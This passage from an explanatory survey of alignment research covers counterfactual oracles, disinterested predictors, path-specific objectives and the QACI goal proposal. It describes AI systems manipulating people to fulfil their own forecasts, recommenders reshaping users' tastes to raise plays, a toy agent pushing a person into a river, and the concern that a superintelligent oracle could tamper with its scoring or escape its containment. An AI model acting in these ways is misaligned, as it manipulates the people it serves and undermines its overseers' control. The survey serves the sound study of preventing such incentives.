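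I is 1 if the software erased the answer and 0 otherwise, so the oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. S is a scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², that gives the highest average reward when the answer o is the true average of F. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. It gains nothing from a self-fulfilling answer, because an answer can make itself come true only if people read it, and in that case the reward is zero.

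Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have made 6, the outcomes are:

| Prediction | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 |
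| 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 |

An oracle scored on predictions that people read could get a perfect score by predicting 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict the profits companies made when nobody read its predictions, and its error on those profits fell to zero. It still made errors for companies whose predictions people had read, because those predictions had changed the profits.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the result with a diagram of two worlds, one where people read the oracle's answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the world where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world where people do.

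Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked whether the design needed a reward. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) replied that it did not, and that a system trained just to predict the next observation could work the same way.

### What erasure costs

With an erasure rate of 1%, 10,000 questions yield about 100 training cases, and the oracle learns nothing from the rest. Raising the rate to 10% yields about 1,000 cases but leaves about 1,000 questions unanswered. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions in one episode and add the scores together, so 100 erasures of 20 questions each would give 2,000 scored answers. But if all 20 questions in an episode concern the same listener on the same day, they provide much less information than 20 separate cases.

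The outcome also has to be measurable without the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking an oracle whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle can learn from this question only if someone tests the treatment after the software has erased the answer.

Training only on outcomes the AI did not affect also limits what it can learn about preferences. Suppose a music service withholds a random 1% of its recommendations and trains on what listeners play instead. Much as courts can learn how a judge decides unaided by withholding advice on random cases, the service will learn what listeners choose without its help. But it won't learn whether they would have liked an obscure record they never found. To learn that, it would have to show them records chosen at random.

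*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the AI uses to choose its answer. No real answers are erased, but the prediction's accuracy depends on how well the model represents a world in which nobody reads the prediction.

The automated scoring must also be impossible to manipulate, a requirement that is hard to meet when Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an arbitrarily superintelligent oracle. Participants in a forum discussion, *problems with counterfactual oracles*, ask how anyone could secure the scoring and containment against such a system, and find it unclear what capabilities the design assumes.

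### Influence that erasure leaves in

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false as soon as someone reads the answer. If the oracle predicts a profit of 6 for next quarter on that premise, but publishing the prediction will lead to a profit of 7.8, an investor needs the second figure. The objection is serious for forecasts but matters less for preference signals, because there the designer wants the unread case as the baseline.

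That baseline is free only of the erased answer's influence. Any lasting changes from earlier answers remain, as with random slots in a feed.

A system rewarded for its total score over many episodes could also have an incentive to manipulate people. It could use the 99 answers they read to make them more predictable in the hundredth episode. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the system to maximize its reward in each episode separately. This removes the reward for changing people over time, but its answers can still change them as a side effect.

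Several oracles can also contaminate each other's training cases. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against erasing one oracle's answer and then putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

The effect can be large. Suppose two firms run counterfactual oracles, each with its own 1% erasure rate, and both predict the profit of the company that would make 6. When one firm erases its answer, people still read the other's 99% of the time. If they react as in the experiment, a prediction p that both oracles settle on must satisfy

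p = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6p)

The solution is about 10.4, almost the same as the self-fulfilling prediction of 10.5. Nearly all the influence has returned, even though each oracle trains only on its own unread answers. If the firms used one shared random draw to decide when to erase both answers, the prediction would go back to 6. The competing firms would have to cooperate and know that they were answering the same question.

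### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

To get the same protection without erasing real answers, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals. Users could ask it how likely an event would be if its output were immediately deleted. But if that assumption contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid. As a safeguard, the paper proposes using a second copy of the system to judge whether revealing the first copy's answer would cause harm, without changing the answer.

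In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) focus on how the predictor is trained more than on the question it is asked. It learns from a fixed dataset, and the effects of its published predictions never enter the same training run. Developers also may not choose between versions of the model based on their performance after release. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues argue, training on human ratings explicitly rewards a system for its effects on the raters.

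One objection is that a capable system trained to reduce its errors might learn to make the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that nothing in the training would reward this. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most

C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among models with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 10, training could raise the share to at most 1 in 100,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small but have not measured them for a real system.

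A fixed dataset may still be contaminated by AI influence. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add observed consequences to a larger dataset for a later training run. The predictor trained in that run would then learn from any lasting changes the earlier predictor caused, even though the earlier one had no incentive to cause them.

Bengio and colleagues' treatment of opinions is more helpful. Their dataset would record "Red is the best color" as something a particular person said, rather than as a fact about red. Keeping the speaker, source and date could help developers separate statements people made before using an AI from those they made afterward. So far, Bengio and colleagues have specified what converting ordinary text into such records must achieve, but they don't have a finished algorithm for doing it. They also leave open whether their guarantees hold when several predictors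 interact.

Sometimes more than one prediction would make itself true if published. Heitzig's example is a startup whose investors read the forecast. Announcing either a 10% or a 90% chance of success would make that figure correct, so an AI that picks between them is deciding the company's chance of success. Bengio and colleagues give the choice to separate software that follows published criteria. Heitzig proposes that the AI report a range calculated by a fixed rule, so that it has no choice to make.

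In simple cases, the range runs from the outcome if the AI gives no information to the outcome people would reach by repeatedly updating the forecast. For the company that would make 6, the successive forecasts are 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on towards 10.5, so the AI would report "6 to 10.5". This range includes the uninfluenced figure and also accounts for the effect of publication. But calculating it requires knowing how people would react to every possible answer, and only the published answer's outcome can be observed. Heitzig lists this as an open problem.

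### Path-specific objectives

Unlike an oracle, which only answers questions, a recommender has to act on people all the time. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a reward for such systems that excludes any gain they make by changing what people want.

The designer first marks part of the world as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to say what state it should be in and that deliberately manipulating it could easily do harm. Farquhar and colleagues' examples include political beliefs, which a company arguably should not rank from better to worse.

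For the jazz and folk listener, the causal diagram has three variables: the recommendations, the listener's taste and the number of plays. One arrow runs directly from recommendations to plays, because people play well-chosen records. Another runs from recommendations to taste, and a third from taste to plays. The system can therefore increase plays by choosing better records or by changing the listener's taste.

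To remove the second incentive, the designer deletes the arrow from recommendations to taste when calculating the reward. If a is the system's action, ā is a harmless default action and Z is the listener's taste, then:

- the ordinary reward is U(a, Z after a)
- the path-specific reward is U(a, Z after ā)

Suppose the service offers 100 records a month for two months. It can choose better records from both genres, which raises the play rate from 50% to 55%. Or it can offer only jazz, which gains no extra plays at first but raises the listener's taste for jazz to 70% by the second month.

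| Plan | Month 1 plays | Month 2 plays | Month 2 plays with taste held at baseline | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better records | 55 | 55 | 55 | 110 | 110 |
| Only jazz | 50 | 70 | 50 | 120 | 100 |

The ordinary reward favours the jazz campaign, and the path-specific reward favours the better records.

The fourth column is the difficult one. Nobody can observe how a listener would respond in the second month after being offered only jazz but keeping the taste they would have had otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify these effects. The designer needs a simulation or further assumptions, and can set the baseline in one of three ways:

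- Simulate how taste would develop under a trusted default system. Natural preference shifts, which use a random recommender, are one example.
- Assume a rule for how taste normally changes.
- Hold taste at its current or initial value.

The first option is the most principled but requires the best model. The last needs only a record of the listener's taste, and works if that taste would have changed little without the AI. Farquhar and colleagues show that it covers some earlier proposals, such as learning a model of someone's preferences and freezing it before the AI acts.

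### What happened in the simulations

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the idea in a toy world where an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point, and the short route earns 10 but has a person standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective, which treats the person's position as delicate, takes the long route.

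They then made the second agent act at random 10% of the time. Sometimes it pushed the person in by accident, and then it deliberately took the cleared route. Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, since an agent should usually adapt to the actual state of the world. Similarly, a system that accidentally makes someone a jazz fan may then cater to the new taste. Whether it does depends on the baseline, because a baseline fixed at the listener's original taste would not reflect the change.

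The second test used simulated recommenders, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who got good recommendations came back more often. Every ten steps, the software replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best, which favoured recommenders that had made their users more predictable. Scoring the recommenders with users' tastes held at a baseline slowed the drift in tastes. All three kinds of baseline worked about equally well, caused no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time.

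Tastes still drifted even when the recommendations were random. A path-specific objective removes the reward for changing people, but it does not stop a system from changing them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say the objective is safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable because people already encounter influences from many directions. But they also describe a case where this would fail because the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalize them.

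Kanwal and Tran propose a limit that would also cover accidental changes. They measure the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline system, and limit how large it can grow within a given period. The two ideas could be combined, with one removing the incentive and the other capping the side effects. Both require estimating what the person would have wanted under the baseline.

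### Goals taken from uninfluenced human answers

Designers can also define the AI's goal in terms of what a person would have said if the AI had not acted. For example, an assistant could ask a listener "Which do you prefer, jazz or folk?" or "You prefer jazz, don't you?" If its goal depends on the actual reply, it can gain by asking the leading question whenever jazz is easier to supply. It has nothing to gain from that question if its goal depends on the reply the listener would have given without its influence, and asking it only makes the actual reply less informative. Farquhar and colleagues treat earlier proposals of this kind, known as *counterfactual reward functions*, as another use of a simulated baseline.

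The most ambitious version is the *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI, from Tamsin Leake of the research organization Orthogonal. It uses a period before the AI exists to define the AI's goal:

1. On Monday, a computer generates a large file of random data, called the question. A person who understands the plan spends the day with it and saves a second file, called the answer.
2. On Tuesday, the developers switch on the AI.
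3. Its goal is to choose the action that would score highest according to a hypothetical answer, the one the person would have saved on Monday if the first file had contained a request such as "return a good scoring of actions".

The random data serves as a label for locating that computer on that day in a mathematical description of the world, because it is so unlikely to occur anywhere else. The person's real answer only marks where the hypothetical one would have appeared, so it has no special authority. *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* argues that data connected to a person is an easier target to define than a physical goal, such as making as many diamonds as possible.

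Leake and Persson set out the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. They consider possible universes and ways of finding the two files in each, giving more weight to simpler descriptions. They replace the question, follow the altered world forwards and look for an answer. Each answer must carry a code computed from the question, which helps distinguish the answer from other data. The answer is a piece of mathematics that scores the AI's possible actions, and it can call for further hypothetical question-and-answer sessions, so the person could in effect think about the problem for much longer than a day.

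What the AI does on Tuesday can't change what the person would have written on Monday, so the goal is protected from the AI's advice and from any lasting changes it causes. But the person may have used chatbots and recommender systems for years before that Monday, and those systems would have influenced the answer. The answer would also come from only one person. Orthogonal accepts that the design gives that person the power to pursue their own values, and says it wanted this anyway.

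Nobody could calculate the answer exactly, since that would mean computing the history of the universe. Leake argues in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* that the AI only has to make good guesses. People can guess whether an acquaintance is more likely to be thinking about his father or the pope's uncle, even though they couldn't calculate that exactly either. A sufficiently capable AI should guess at least as well, and it could ask people for help.

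This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a good guesser is no use if the mathematics identifies the wrong thing. It might find the files in a universe unlike this one, or alter the question in a way that also changes the person. Leake treats this as a separate problem, to be solved assuming a good guesser exists. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* concedes that the method for extracting the files would return garbage in the vast majority of worlds. The hope is that the correct cases would agree often enough to outweigh the noise.

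QACI has not been implemented. Leake and Persson believe they have filled in most of the critical details, but they mark some definitions as tentative, including how to combine the scores from different possible answers. The plan also needs an AI that reliably pursues a mathematically defined goal and affects the world only through its chosen action. Leake considers building such an AI a narrower problem than the usual alignment problem, but still a hard one.
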